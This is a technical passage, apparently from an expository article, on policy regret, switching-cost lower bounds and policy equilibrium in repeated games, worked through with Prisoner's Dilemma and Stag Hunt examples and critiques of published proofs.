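With B = 100 the two terms are equal, and the bound is 0.02 per round. In general, they are equal when B = m^(2/3) T^(1/3), which gives a bound of 2m^(1/3) T^(2/3). If Ann doesn't know m, she can set B = T^(1/3). The bound is then (m + 1)T^(2/3), which grows faster with the length of Bob's memory. For m = 8 and a million rounds, the bound is 40,000 if she knows m and 90,000 if she does not.

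Arora, Dekel and Tewari apply the method to Exp3, a relative of multiplicative weights for players who see only their own payoff. With Exp3's actual constants, two actions and m = 1, the bound over a million rounds is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. Against tit-for-tat, Ann would therefore average at least about 0.557 a round, while her average under ordinary multiplicative weights would drift towards 0.2. In blocks of 100 rounds, cooperation averages 0.6 if she also cooperated in the previous block and 0.594 if she defected. Defection averages 0.208 after a block of cooperation and 0.2 after a block of defection. Exp3 learns to cooperate because it updates on these block averages.

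Ann has to use an algorithm of this kind even if she can see Bob's moves. During a block of cooperation, she could calculate that defecting would have earned 1.0 against each of his moves. An algorithm given this figure would learn to defect, because the figure leaves out Bob's reaction.

### Whether a learner can do better than T^(2/3)

Merhav and colleagues had already achieved regret of order T^(2/3) for players who see what every action would have earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari matched that rate for players who see only their own payoff (bandit feedback). They left open whether any algorithm could beat it.

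Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that, with bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret below about T^(2/3) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Their opponent charges Ann 1 whenever she changes her action, so it only has to remember the previous round. The payoffs of her two actions rise and fall together along a random path, and one action is always better by a gap of roughly T^(−1/3). While Ann stays with one action, she sees its payoffs but cannot tell whether it is the better one. She can find out only by switching, and she needs about T^(2/3) switches to be reasonably sure. If she makes them, the charges add up to about T^(2/3). If she does not, she often stays with the worse action and loses the gap in every round, which also adds up to about T^(2/3).

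The random path must stay between 0 and 1 and force Ann to switch repeatedly to find the gap between the two actions. If each round's payoff were drawn independently, she could average many rounds of one action, switch once and average the other. An ordinary random walk would hide the gap but drift outside the range. Dekel and colleagues instead let each round build on an earlier one. They find the earlier round by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Every payoff is then the sum of about log₂ T random steps, which keeps the path in range while still forcing Ann to switch.

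The proven minimum for k actions is k^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T). For two actions and a million rounds, that is about 6, while the upper bound is 42,700. The theorem establishes how fast regret must grow, but it barely constrains how large regret is in games of ordinary length.

Dekel and colleagues also showed why Exp3 needs the blocks. On some payoff sequences, the number of times the unmodified algorithm switches actions grows almost in proportion to T. If each switch subtracts 1 from the player's payoff, the algorithm's policy regret also grows almost in proportion to T.

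A learner who sees what the other action would have earned can identify the better action without switching, so the achievable regret under switching charges drops to order √T. This feedback does not always help against opponents with memory. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed an opponent who gives both current actions the same payoff, based only on Ann's actions in the previous two rounds. Seeing both payoffs therefore teaches Ann no more than a bandit player would learn. This forces a regret of order T^(2/3), although the proof lets payoffs drift outside a fixed range. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, closed the remaining gap with a similar construction that has bounded payoffs and a memory of one round.

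Up to logarithmic factors, the best guarantees are:

| Opponent | Ann sees what both actions would have earned this round | Ann sees only her own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her past actions | √T | √T |
| Charges her for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Reacts to her last m actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

These are worst cases, in which the opponent's reactions change from round to round, whereas tit-for-tat is a fixed rule. If Ann knew that Bob's rule was fixed and depended only on the previous round, she could cooperate twice, defect twice and compare the second payoff from each pair, 0.6 and 0.2. She would then cooperate for the rest of the game, and her total policy regret would be 0.6 however long they played.

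Between these extremes, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers a learner who plays many episodes of a game with a hidden state. The opponent follows a fixed rule that depends on the learner's last m policies and responds only slightly to small changes in them. The learner keeps its first policy for up to 2 episodes, the next for up to 4, then 8 and so on, and switches early if the data don't fit the model used to choose the policy. The learner therefore rarely changes policy, and the regret from the opponent still reacting to earlier policies grows only with log T, compared with mT/B for fixed blocks. Total regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

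Smoothness also helps when the learner chooses from a continuous range. *Online convex optimization*, which studies such problems when the losses are convex, has its own version of policy regret. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) describes a 2015 result by Anava and others, in which a learner adjusts gradually using the loss each constant choice would have incurred. Because the choices change slowly, past play resembles constant play, and policy regret is of order √T. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg, 2022) extends this to losses that depend on the entire past, with a bound of order √(HT), where H measures how strongly past decisions can affect present losses. To use Anava's method against Bob, Ann would need to know how he would have reacted to constant play, which is what she is trying to find out.

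### When the two regrets conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret. For some payoff rules, every sequence of actions has high regret by at least one of the two measures, so policy regret is not a stricter version of external regret.

In their example, Ann plays 0 or 1 in each round, and her payoff depends on this action and the two before it. She earns 1/2 if all three are 1. She earns 1 if the previous two are 1 and the current one is 0. Otherwise she earns nothing.

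Always playing 1 earns 1/2 a round from the third round on, or T/2 − 1 in total, while always playing 0 earns nothing. The benchmark for policy regret is therefore T/2 − 1, and a player who always plays 1 has no policy regret. But in each round from the third on, given the 1s she has already played, she would have earned 1 by playing 0, so her external regret is T/2 − 1.

To prove that no other sequence avoids the conflict, we count the rounds that come right after two 1s. Let x be the number in which Ann plays 1 again, and y the number in which she plays 0.

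- She earns x/2 + y in total.
- Given her actual past, always choosing 0 would have earned x + y, and always choosing 1 half as much. Her external regret is therefore x/2.
- Each of the y rounds completes a run of 1, 1, 0. These runs cannot overlap, so y is at most T/3.
- Her policy regret is T/2 − 1 − x/2 − y, which is at least T/6 − 1 − x/2.

Adding the two regrets gives at least T/6 − 1, so at least one of them must grow in proportion to T.

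If Ann repeats 1, 1, 0, she earns 1/3 a round and has no external regret, but her policy regret is about T/6. The published proof mistakenly assumes that a player with low external regret earns almost nothing per round. The theorem still holds, with T/6 in place of the paper's T/2. The example needs a payoff that depends on two past actions. If it depended on only one, Ann could alternate between 1 and 0, earn 1/2 a round and have neither kind of regret.

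The Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same conflict when Bob plays tit-for-tat, even though he remembers only one round. Ignoring the first and last rounds, Ann's results per round are:

| Ann's play | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Let c be the share of rounds in which Ann cooperates and s the share in which she defects just after cooperating. Her external regret per round is 0.4c − 0.2s, and her policy regret is 0.4 − 0.4c − 0.2s. Their sum is 0.4 − 0.4s. Since s is at most one half, the sum is at least 0.2, so Ann cannot make both regrets vanish.

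The conflict arises because Bob reacts sharply to Ann's last action. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that it disappears when both players use algorithms that have low external regret and are stable, meaning that their next move hardly changes if the opponent's last few actions are altered. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because changing Ann's last action reverses Bob's next move.

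## Policy equilibrium, its definition and worked examples

When both players keep external regret low, the record of their actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Policy regret also depends on how the other player would have reacted to different actions. Suppose Ann and Bob have both defected for a hundred rounds. If Bob would have defected whatever Ann did, she has no policy regret. If Bob was copying her, her policy regret is about 0.4 a round. The actions are the same in both cases, so an equilibrium concept for players without policy regret has to include those reactions. Arora and colleagues designed policy equilibrium to do this.

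### Reaction functions in place of actions

Suppose each player remembers only the other's last action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player then has four possible reaction functions:

| Function | Next action if the other cooperated | Next action if the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Copy (tit-for-tat) | Cooperate | Defect |
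| Reverse | Defect | Cooperate |

Ann's function f maps Bob's last action to her next one, and Bob's function g maps Ann's last action to his next one. There are sixteen pairs (f, g). A policy equilibrium is a joint distribution π over these pairs, whereas a coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over pairs of actions.

In each round the players draw a pair of functions from π and apply them to what happened in the round before. Because they draw again every round, π can describe random responses. For example, if Bob draws "copy" 60% of the time and "always cooperate" 40% of the time, he forgives 40% of defections. The two draws may also be correlated, as when two hunters base their choices on the same coin flip. If the players remember nothing, every function is constant and π is an ordinary distribution over pairs of actions.

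### From functions to payoffs

The action a function chooses depends on the previous round, so we can't calculate the payoff of π until we know which situations the players end up in. Arora and colleagues work these out with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The state is the pair of actions from the last round. If that pair was (a, b), the probability that the next is (a′, b′) is the total weight π gives to pairs of functions (f, g) with f(b) = a′ and g(a) = b′.

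A distribution σ over pairs of actions is stationary if, whenever one round's actions have distribution σ, the next round's do too. σ gives the long-run share of rounds the players spend in each cell of the payoff matrix, so Ann's payoff is her average stage-game payoff under σ. Every chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution, and some have many.

Now suppose Ann ignores π and plays the same action x in every round, while Bob still draws his functions with the same probabilities. From the second round on, Bob responds to x by playing g(x), so Ann earns the average of u(x, g(x)) over his draws. Her switch produces a second Markov chain, which Arora and colleagues prove has a stationary distribution with this payoff. That stationary distribution is unique because the starting point no longer matters two rounds after the switch.

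The distribution π is a policy equilibrium if its chain has a stationary distribution σ that satisfies both of these conditions:

- for every action x, Ann's average payoff under σ is at least the average of u_A(x, g(x)) over π;
- for every action y, Bob's average payoff under σ is at least the average of u_B(f(y), y) over π.

The same σ must satisfy both players' conditions. The right-hand sides are the benchmark from policy regret, averaged per round, so the conditions mean that neither player has positive policy regret when play follows σ.

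For a memory of m rounds, the functions take the other player's last m actions as input, and the state of the chain is the last m rounds. With two actions and m = 2, each player has 16 functions, which gives 256 pairs, and the chain has 16 states. The chain requires a finite memory, which excludes permanent punishment. The rule "cooperate only if both of us cooperated last round" also falls outside the definition, because it depends on a player's own past action as well as the other's.

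### Two tit-for-tat players

Let π put all its weight on the pair in which both players copy. The chain then has no randomness:

| Last round (Ann, Bob) | Next round (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect, cooperate |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, defect |
| Defect, defect | Defect, defect |

Play can stay in mutual cooperation, stay in mutual defection, or alternate between the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Each of these patterns, and any mixture of them, gives a stationary distribution. The payoffs per round are 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for alternation and 0.2 for mutual defection.

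If Ann switches to constant cooperation, Bob copies her and she earns 0.6. If she switches to constant defection, she earns 0.2. A stationary distribution therefore meets the condition only if it gives her at least 0.6, and only mutual cooperation does. The definition requires just one such stationary distribution σ, so the distribution π is a policy equilibrium.

Alternation and mutual defection fail with these particular functions but can be policy equilibria with others. If both players always defect, mutual defection is a policy equilibrium, since a player who switched to constant cooperation would earn 0 instead of 0.2. For alternation, suppose that in each round a shared random draw makes both players copy the other's last action with probability 0.8 and both reverse it with probability 0.2. Starting from a round in which one player defected alone, exactly one player defects in every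 later round, and each does so half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. Against these reactions, constant cooperation would earn 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and constant defection would earn 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36.

The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has policy equilibria with very different payoffs, although none gives a player less than 0.2, because constant defection always earns at least that much. Its only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so mutual cooperation between copying players is a policy equilibrium but not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

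### Rewarding the action that pays less

Arora and colleagues illustrate the difference with another game. Ann chooses between a and b, and Bob between c1 and c2. Bob earns 1 whatever happens. Ann's payoffs are:

| | Bob plays c1 | Bob plays c2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Ann plays b** | 1 | 0 |

Ann and Bob are in a policy equilibrium if Ann always plays a, and Bob plays c1 after Ann has played a and c2 after she has played b. From any starting point, the players reach (a, c1) within two rounds and stay there, so the chain has a single stationary distribution and Ann earns 3/4. If she always played b, Bob would always play c2 and she would earn 0. Bob cannot gain from any switch because his payoff never changes.

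It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. If Bob's moves stayed at c1, Ann would earn 1 from b, 1/4 more than she gets. In any coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, (a, c1) must have probability zero, because Ann would gain from switching to b whenever it occurs and lose nothing otherwise.

If Ann alternated between a and b, she would have no external regret, since Bob would play c1 only in the rounds in which she plays b. But she would earn 1 and 0 in turn, an average of 1/2, and so have a policy regret of 1/4 a round. If a earned 1/2 against c1 instead of 3/4, alternating would earn as much as always playing a, and Ann could avoid both kinds of regret.

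Always playing a is Ann's best reply among all strategies, including those that depend on history, because each time she plays b after a she gains 1/4 and loses 3/4 in the next round. With discounting, the pair of strategies is also subgame-perfect when the discount factor is at least 1/3.

The example is less persuasive as a model of two self-interested players. Bob is willing to punish Ann only because he doesn't care what he plays, and he has no more reason to reward a than to reward b. The two concepts differ in the same way for the copying players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players have something at stake.

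### Why every coarse correlated equilibrium is included

Arora and colleagues prove that for every coarse correlated equilibrium σ of a two-player game, some policy equilibrium has σ as a stationary distribution. This can be proved by drawing a pair of actions (x, y) from σ in each round and letting Ann's function be "always x" and Bob's "always y". The next pair of actions then has distribution σ whatever happened before, so σ is the only stationary distribution. If Ann switches to a fixed action, Bob's moves have the same probabilities as before because his functions are constant. The conditions for a policy equilibrium then become the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which σ satisfies.

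For example, the coin toss in the Stag Hunt corresponds to a π that puts half its weight on the pair "always stag, always stag" and half on "always hare, always hare".

The published proof is longer because it constructs a pair of learning algorithms that reach σ. The players divide T rounds into batches of √T rounds and draw their actions from σ. After each batch they check whether the action frequencies so far are close to σ. If not, they play one more batch from σ and then use Exp3, the bandit algorithm, for the rest of the game. This one-batch delay makes the algorithms stable, because changing the opponent's last few moves cannot affect what a player does in the current batch. Stable algorithms with low external regret also have low policy regret, and by the convergence theorem in the next section their play approaches the set of policy equilibria. The construction shows that learners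 could reach any coarse correlated equilibrium, although the players in it know their target in advance.

The game with a and b shows that the reverse inclusion fails, so the coarse correlated equilibria are a strict subset of what policy equilibria allow. A larger set can contain worse outcomes as well as better ones. Arora and colleagues note that in smooth games, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium, and they leave open whether this also holds for policy equilibria.

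### When alternating beats every constant action

A small game shows how bad a policy equilibrium can be for one player. Ann and Bob each choose X or Y. Ann earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, while Bob's payoff is always the same. Bob copies Ann's previous action, and Ann always plays X.

Bob then plays X too, so Ann earns 0, the lowest possible payoff. If she switched to always playing Y, Bob would play Y and she would still earn 0. Switching to the other constant action doesn't help her, so this is a policy equilibrium. But if Ann alternated between X and Y, Bob would always play her previous action, and she would earn 1, the highest possible payoff, in every round. The pair of strategies is therefore not a repeated-game equilibrium.

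Ann could do better without a memory by tossing a coin in each round. Her action would then differ from Bob's half the time, and she would average 1/2. She can guarantee this much against any opponent, so 1/2 is her minimax value, and no repeated-game equilibrium can give her less when payoffs are long-run averages. Every coarse correlated equilibrium also gives her at least 1/2, because one of her two fixed actions must differ from Bob's move in at least half the rounds.

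With external regret, adding randomised fixed strategies to the comparator makes no difference, because randomising between two actions earns an average of their payoffs, which cannot exceed the higher one. This doesn't hold for policy regret, because Bob reacts to Ann's last action. When Ann randomises, both players' moves change, and in this example she earns more than she would with either constant action.

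The same problem can occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and forgives a defection with probability 0.4, independently of the other player. Once both cooperate they continue to do so, and from any other state they eventually get there, so mutual cooperation is the only stationary distribution. Ann's options against Bob are:

| Ann's play | Her average payoff |
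|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 |
| Always defect | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52 |
| Alternate | (1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.62 |

This is a policy equilibrium because no constant action earns more than 0.6, but alternating between cooperation and defection earns 0.62. When Ann alternates, she defects in rounds in which Bob is rewarding her last cooperation, and the defection lowers her next payoff only when he does not forgive it. In general, constant defection earns no more than constant cooperation as long as Bob forgives at most half of all defections, but alternating earns no more only if he forgives at most a third.

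### How many deviations need testing

A full test for a repeated-game equilibrium would compare Ann's payoff with what she would get from every other possible strategy. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, show that far fewer comparisons are enough when payoffs are long-run averages and Bob reacts only to Ann's last n actions. Ann gains nothing by using information that Bob ignores, so she has a best reply that depends only on her own last n actions. They also prove that at least one best reply of this kind involves no randomising.

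With n = 1 and two actions, this leaves Ann four rules: always play one action, always play the other, repeat her last action, or alternate between the two. Repeating her last action is equivalent to playing a constant action, so alternating is the only relevant deviation that the definition of policy equilibrium omits. Therefore, if the players draw their functions independently and remember one round, a policy equilibrium in which neither gains from alternating is an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their opening moves lead to the stationary distribution that passes the test.

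In some games, a player gains nothing even by alternating between actions. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) build on their earlier result that in such games some constant action is always a best reply to a player who reacts only to the opponent's last action. This is because total payoffs depend only on how often each player chooses each action, not on the order.

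For example, if Ann alternates against a copying opponent, she earns the average payoff of the two cells in which the players' actions differ. If she plays constantly, she earns the payoff of one of the two cells in which they match. In an additive game, these two pairs of cells have the same total, so alternating earns the average of the two constant payoffs and cannot beat the higher one. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0 is not additive, because the differing cells total 1.0 and the matching cells total 0.8. The game of X and Y is not additive either, since the corresponding totals are 2 and 0.

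Checking for an equilibrium takes more tests when players have longer memories, even in an additive game. Glynatsi and colleagues study the donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. They find that, with a memory of two rounds, a strategy that always rewards full cooperation is an equilibrium with itself if neither constant defection nor strict alternation between cooperation and defection does better against it. A memory of three rounds requires checking five deviations, including two cooperations followed by a defection. The policy-equilibrium test still uses only the constant actions, so it leaves more deviations unchecked as memory grows.

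Arora and colleagues raise this limitation and ask what would happen if deviations could be more complicated than a single action. A later section covers the work of Liu and colleagues, who let the comparator be a history-dependent strategy.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A policy equilibrium requires that Ann not gain by deviating, given Bob's reaction, but it does not require that Bob would want to react that way. Two copying players always cooperate under σ, so the rounds in which one would have to punish the other do not affect either player's payoff.

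If Ann defected once by mistake, Bob would rather let it pass than copy her and start a run of alternating defections. Mutual cooperation still passes the policy equilibrium test because of his threat to punish her. Subgame perfection excludes threats that a player would rather not carry out, so it excludes the pair of tit-for-tat players.

The definition also ignores payoffs lost while moving from one pattern to another, because stationary distributions describe only the long run. Two tit-for-tat players form a repeated-game equilibrium only if their discount factor is at least 2/3, but they form a policy equilibrium at any discount factor. The concept therefore suits learners who compare average payoffs over long periods better than those who care more about the near future.

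### Which stationary distribution the players reach

The definition requires only that some stationary distribution passes the test, not that the players reach it. If Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat but Bob opens with a defection, they take turns defecting forever and average 0.5 each, even though their pair of functions is a policy equilibrium. But in the equilibria that Lesigang and colleagues study, the opening moves must lead to a stationary distribution that satisfies the equilibrium conditions.

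A NeurIPS referee of the paper by Arora and colleagues made the same criticism and also asked why the new concept was better than existing ones for repeated games. Arora and colleagues replied that the definition does not depend on a unique stationary distribution. Their convergence theorem partly supports this reply, because it concerns the actions that two learners with low policy regret actually take, so any distribution their play approaches must satisfy the conditions. The criticism still applies to policy equilibrium as a description of how players with given functions will behave.

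The referee suggested mixing a uniform distribution into the players' choices, which guarantees a single stationary distribution "at a relatively small cost". Liu and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that every player gives at least some minimum probability to a fixed exploratory strategy, so long-run payoffs do not depend on the opening moves.

Random choices considerably lower the payoffs of two tit-for-tat players. Suppose each player copies the other's last action 99% of the time and picks an action at random the other 1%. The random choices occasionally move the players between mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection, and no pattern is easier to leave than the others. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each cell and average 0.45, however rare the random choices are. Constant cooperation would earn Ann 0.597, so the pair is no longer a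 policy equilibrium.

The pair that forgives 40% of defections does pass with the same 1% of random choices, because the players soon return to mutual cooperation after a mistake. Each averages 0.5975, slightly above the 0.597 from constant cooperation, but alternation would earn about 0.618. Adding noise determines which stationary distribution the players reach, but in this case the pair passes even though a history-dependent deviation would earn more.

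### Policy equilibrium among the other concepts

According to Hartline, Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and Moulin and Vial introduced the coarse version in 1978. *Correlated optimin* (2026) notes that a player decides whether to deviate after seeing a recommendation in a correlated equilibrium, but before seeing it in a coarse one.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, as the lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) show. These three concepts concern a single round. The set of policy equilibria is larger and contains all three. The table compares these concepts with the equilibria of the repeated game, using the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.

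| Concept | What it describes | Deviations it tests | Does the other player react? | Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the stage game | Independent choices of action | Any other action | No | Mutual defection |
| Correlated equilibrium | A joint distribution over actions | Another action after seeing one's recommendation | No | Mutual defection |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | A joint distribution over actions | One fixed action, chosen in advance | No | Mutual defection |
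| Policy equilibrium | A joint distribution over reaction functions | One fixed action in every round | Yes | Mutual defection, mutual cooperation, alternation and others |
| Repeated-game equilibrium | A pair of history-dependent strategies | Any history-dependent strategy | Yes | Mutual defection at any δ; cooperation by tit-for-tat if δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | A pair of history-dependent strategies | Any history-dependent strategy, after every history | Yes, and the reaction must itself be a best reply | Mutual defection at any δ; cooperation by permanent punishment if δ ≥ 0.5, but not by tit-for-tat |

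Policy equilibrium and repeated-game equilibrium overlap, but neither contains the other. A repeated-game equilibrium for long-run average payoffs is also a policy equilibrium if each player's strategy reacts only to the other's last few actions, because in a repeated-game equilibrium neither player can gain by switching to a constant action. Permanent punishment is a repeated-game equilibrium but falls outside the definition of policy equilibrium, because it depends on more than the last few actions. The game of X and Y has a policy equilibrium that is not a repeated-game equilibrium, because Ann earns 0 in it and could earn 1 by alternating.

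## What standard no-regret algorithms reach when they play each other

Policy equilibrium describes players whose reactions have settled. Arora and colleagues also proved two theorems about players who are still learning. One gives a condition under which low external regret implies low policy regret, and the other connects low policy regret to policy equilibrium.

### Stable algorithms

The condition is that both players' algorithms are stable. Suppose that, for each round, we change the last m actions Bob saw Ann play and see how his probabilities for the next round shift. We add up the sizes of the shifts across all his actions, and let S(T) be the total over T rounds. Bob's algorithm is stable if S(T) grows more slowly than T, whatever replacement actions we choose.

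A player who always repeats one action is perfectly stable, so stability alone does not show that a player is learning. Tit-for-tat is as unstable as possible.

Multiplicative weights is stable because each round changes the weights only slightly. With two actions and a learning rate of ε, replacing one of Ann's actions changes the logarithm of the ratio between Bob's two weights by at most 2ε. His probability of cooperating changes by at most a quarter of that, so m replacements shift it by at most mε/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the usual learning rate is 0.0083, and one replacement moves his probability by at most 0.0042. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit is 0.0004, because Bob gains either 0.2 or 0.4 by defecting, depending on Ann's action. The learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, so S(T) is of order m√T.

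Exp3, the version for players who see only their own payoff, can change its action probabilities more abruptly. It divides each payoff by the probability of the action chosen, so an unlikely action has a large effect when it is played. Arora and colleagues show that, on average, the rarity of such actions offsets their larger effect. Exp3 therefore has the same bound of order m√T, with S(T) averaged over the algorithm's random choices.

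### From low external regret to low policy regret

The first theorem states that if both players use stable algorithms with vanishing external regret, both also have vanishing policy regret. To prove it for Ann, we split her policy regret for a fixed action a into two parts:

- the payoff of a against Bob's altered play, minus the payoff of a against his actual play;
- the payoff of a against Bob's actual play, minus what Ann earned.

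The first part is small if Bob is stable, because his altered play is then close to his actual play. The second part is her external regret. Her policy regret is therefore at most her external regret plus a term proportional to S(T).

Using Hartline's bound for external regret, two players with two actions each who both use multiplicative weights have at most this much policy regret per round:

| Actions replaced (m) | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
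|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0058 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.043 |

When m is close to √T, as in the bottom row for 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees almost nothing. For a fixed m, total regret is of order √T, which is better than the T^(2/3) a learner can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent with memory, because a stable opponent cannot punish her sharply.

The conclusion fails without stability. When Ann always defects against tit-for-tat, both players have almost no external regret, but Ann's policy regret is 0.4 per round.

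### Reactions that take thousands of rounds

The theorem uses a narrower definition of policy regret than the one from 2012. In each round, this definition replaces only Ann's last m actions and leaves her earlier ones unchanged. The two definitions agree if Bob remembers only m rounds, but they can differ if he uses multiplicative weights, which keeps a total over the whole game.

The difference matters in the Stag Hunt, where two stag hunters earn 1.0 each and two hare hunters earn 0.5 each. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and use multiplicative weights, they drift towards hunting hares and earn about 0.5 a round. If we replace Ann's last ten actions with stag, Bob still almost always hunts a hare, so she has no policy regret by the 2018 definition. But if she had hunted the stag from the first round, Bob would have learned to join her, and she would have averaged about 0.96 over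 10,000 rounds.

A NeurIPS referee of the paper by Arora and colleagues objected that the modified sequence of actions does not represent a fixed-action policy, but later wrote that the reply had dealt with this concern. The definition suits opponents who react quickly or not at all, and misses an opponent whose reaction is slow but eventually complete.

### Convergence to the set of policy equilibria

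According to the second theorem, if neither player has policy regret, their average play approaches the set of policy equilibria.

1. Arora and colleagues treat the players' record as if a Markov chain had produced it, and estimate how likely each outcome is to follow each other outcome. The shares of rounds spent in each outcome are a stationary distribution of this chain.
2. They construct a distribution over pairs of reaction functions that generates the chain. As the game gets longer, these distributions have at least one limit.
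3. They show that any such limit is a policy equilibrium. Because neither player has policy regret, the equilibrium conditions hold up to an error that shrinks to zero. If a limit violated them, some player would have had regret that did not vanish.

The second step contains an error. With two actions each, there are 256 ways to assign a next outcome to each of the four outcomes, but only 16 pairs of reaction functions, since Ann's function depends only on Bob's last action and Bob's only on hers. The construction spreads probability over all 256 assignments, so the probabilities of the 16 pairs need not add up to 1.

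The theorem itself also fails if reactions can depend on the round number. Suppose Ann and Bob follow these rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ann opens by cooperating:

| Round | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Copies Bob's last action | Cooperates |
| Even | Defects | Copies Ann's last action |

Bob cooperates throughout, while Ann alternates between cooperating and defecting. She earns 0.8 a round, and either constant action would earn her 0.6. He earns 0.3, and constant defection would earn him 0.2. Neither has policy regret, but their play is not a policy equilibrium with a memory of one round. In such an equilibrium, the players draw their reactions from a distribution that stays the same from round to round. Bob cooperates after both of Ann's actions, so that distribution would have to make him always cooperate, and Ann would then earn 1.0 by always defecting.

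The conclusion holds when the players draw their reactions from a fixed distribution. It also holds, by a shorter argument, for stable algorithms with low external regret. Their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and each such equilibrium is a stationary distribution of a policy equilibrium in which the players ignore each other's moves. The result for multiplicative weights and Exp3 therefore still holds.

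Average play approaches a set of equilibria but need not settle on any one of them. Two players in the Stag Hunt could hunt stags for 10 rounds, hares for 100, stags for 1,000, and so on. The share of stag rounds would then swing between about 9% and 91% forever. Neither player would have any regret at any point, because every mixture of the two outcomes is an equilibrium.

### Stable learners reach only the smaller set

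When two stable learners with low external regret play each other, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so they do not reach the additional outcomes that policy equilibria allow. Each learner hardly reacts to the other's recent moves, which makes the policy-regret benchmark almost the same as the external-regret benchmark. Both therefore have low policy regret as well, but this puts no additional requirement on their play.

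In the Prisoner's Dilemma, standard no-regret algorithms reach mutual defection, which is both a policy equilibrium and a one-shot equilibrium. If both players use multiplicative weights over 10,000 rounds and update on expected payoffs, each cooperates in about 330 rounds, almost all of them early. After about 2,450 rounds, each cooperates less than 1% of the time. Neither player could have done better by cooperating in the last few rounds, because the other would have defected anyway.

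Mutual cooperation is a policy equilibrium only if each player's next move depends heavily on the other's last move. Mutual cooperation also leaves both players with high external regret, so no algorithm with vanishing external regret, stable or not, can lead them there. Arora and colleagues do not give a learning algorithm that finds policy equilibria of this kind.

The block method for reducing policy regret does not fill this gap when both players use it. Exp3 run in blocks learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat. But if Bob also holds each action for a block of the same length, he cannot react within the block, so each block is one long round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and both players learn to defect.

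Some standard algorithms reach cooperation, but the theorems don't apply to them. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies bandit algorithms, which learn only from their own payoffs, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Deterministic ones all learn to cooperate, while the outcome for randomised ones depends on how much they randomise and sometimes on the early rounds. In the simplest deterministic case, two identical copies start alike and always choose the same action, so they only receive 0.6 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, and they learn to cooperate. Deterministic bandit algorithms can have low regret when payoffs come from fixed distributions, but no deterministic algorithm has low external regret against every opponent.

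### Is stability too strong an assumption?

Liu and colleagues object that the stability assumption limits how far opponents can adapt, which makes the theorem less useful for repeated games. In a repeated game, a player with a short memory can deter a defection only by responding to recent moves, and a stable algorithm barely responds to them. The theorem thus shows that the two regrets agree when opponents hardly react to the player's moves, so policy regret has almost no reactions to count.

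Some widely used algorithms also fall outside the assumption. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, studied a rule common in poker programs. It keeps a running total of regret for each action, resets negative totals to zero, and plays each action in proportion to its total. When all the totals are close to zero, a small change in them can greatly change the proportions. Farina and colleagues constructed payoffs that make a player switch every round between an even mixture and a single action. These jumps do little harm to the player who makes them, because they occur only when that player's regret is small, but they can raise the opponent's regret. This instability does not help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players start with an even mixture and compute regret from expected payoffs, they defect from the second round on.

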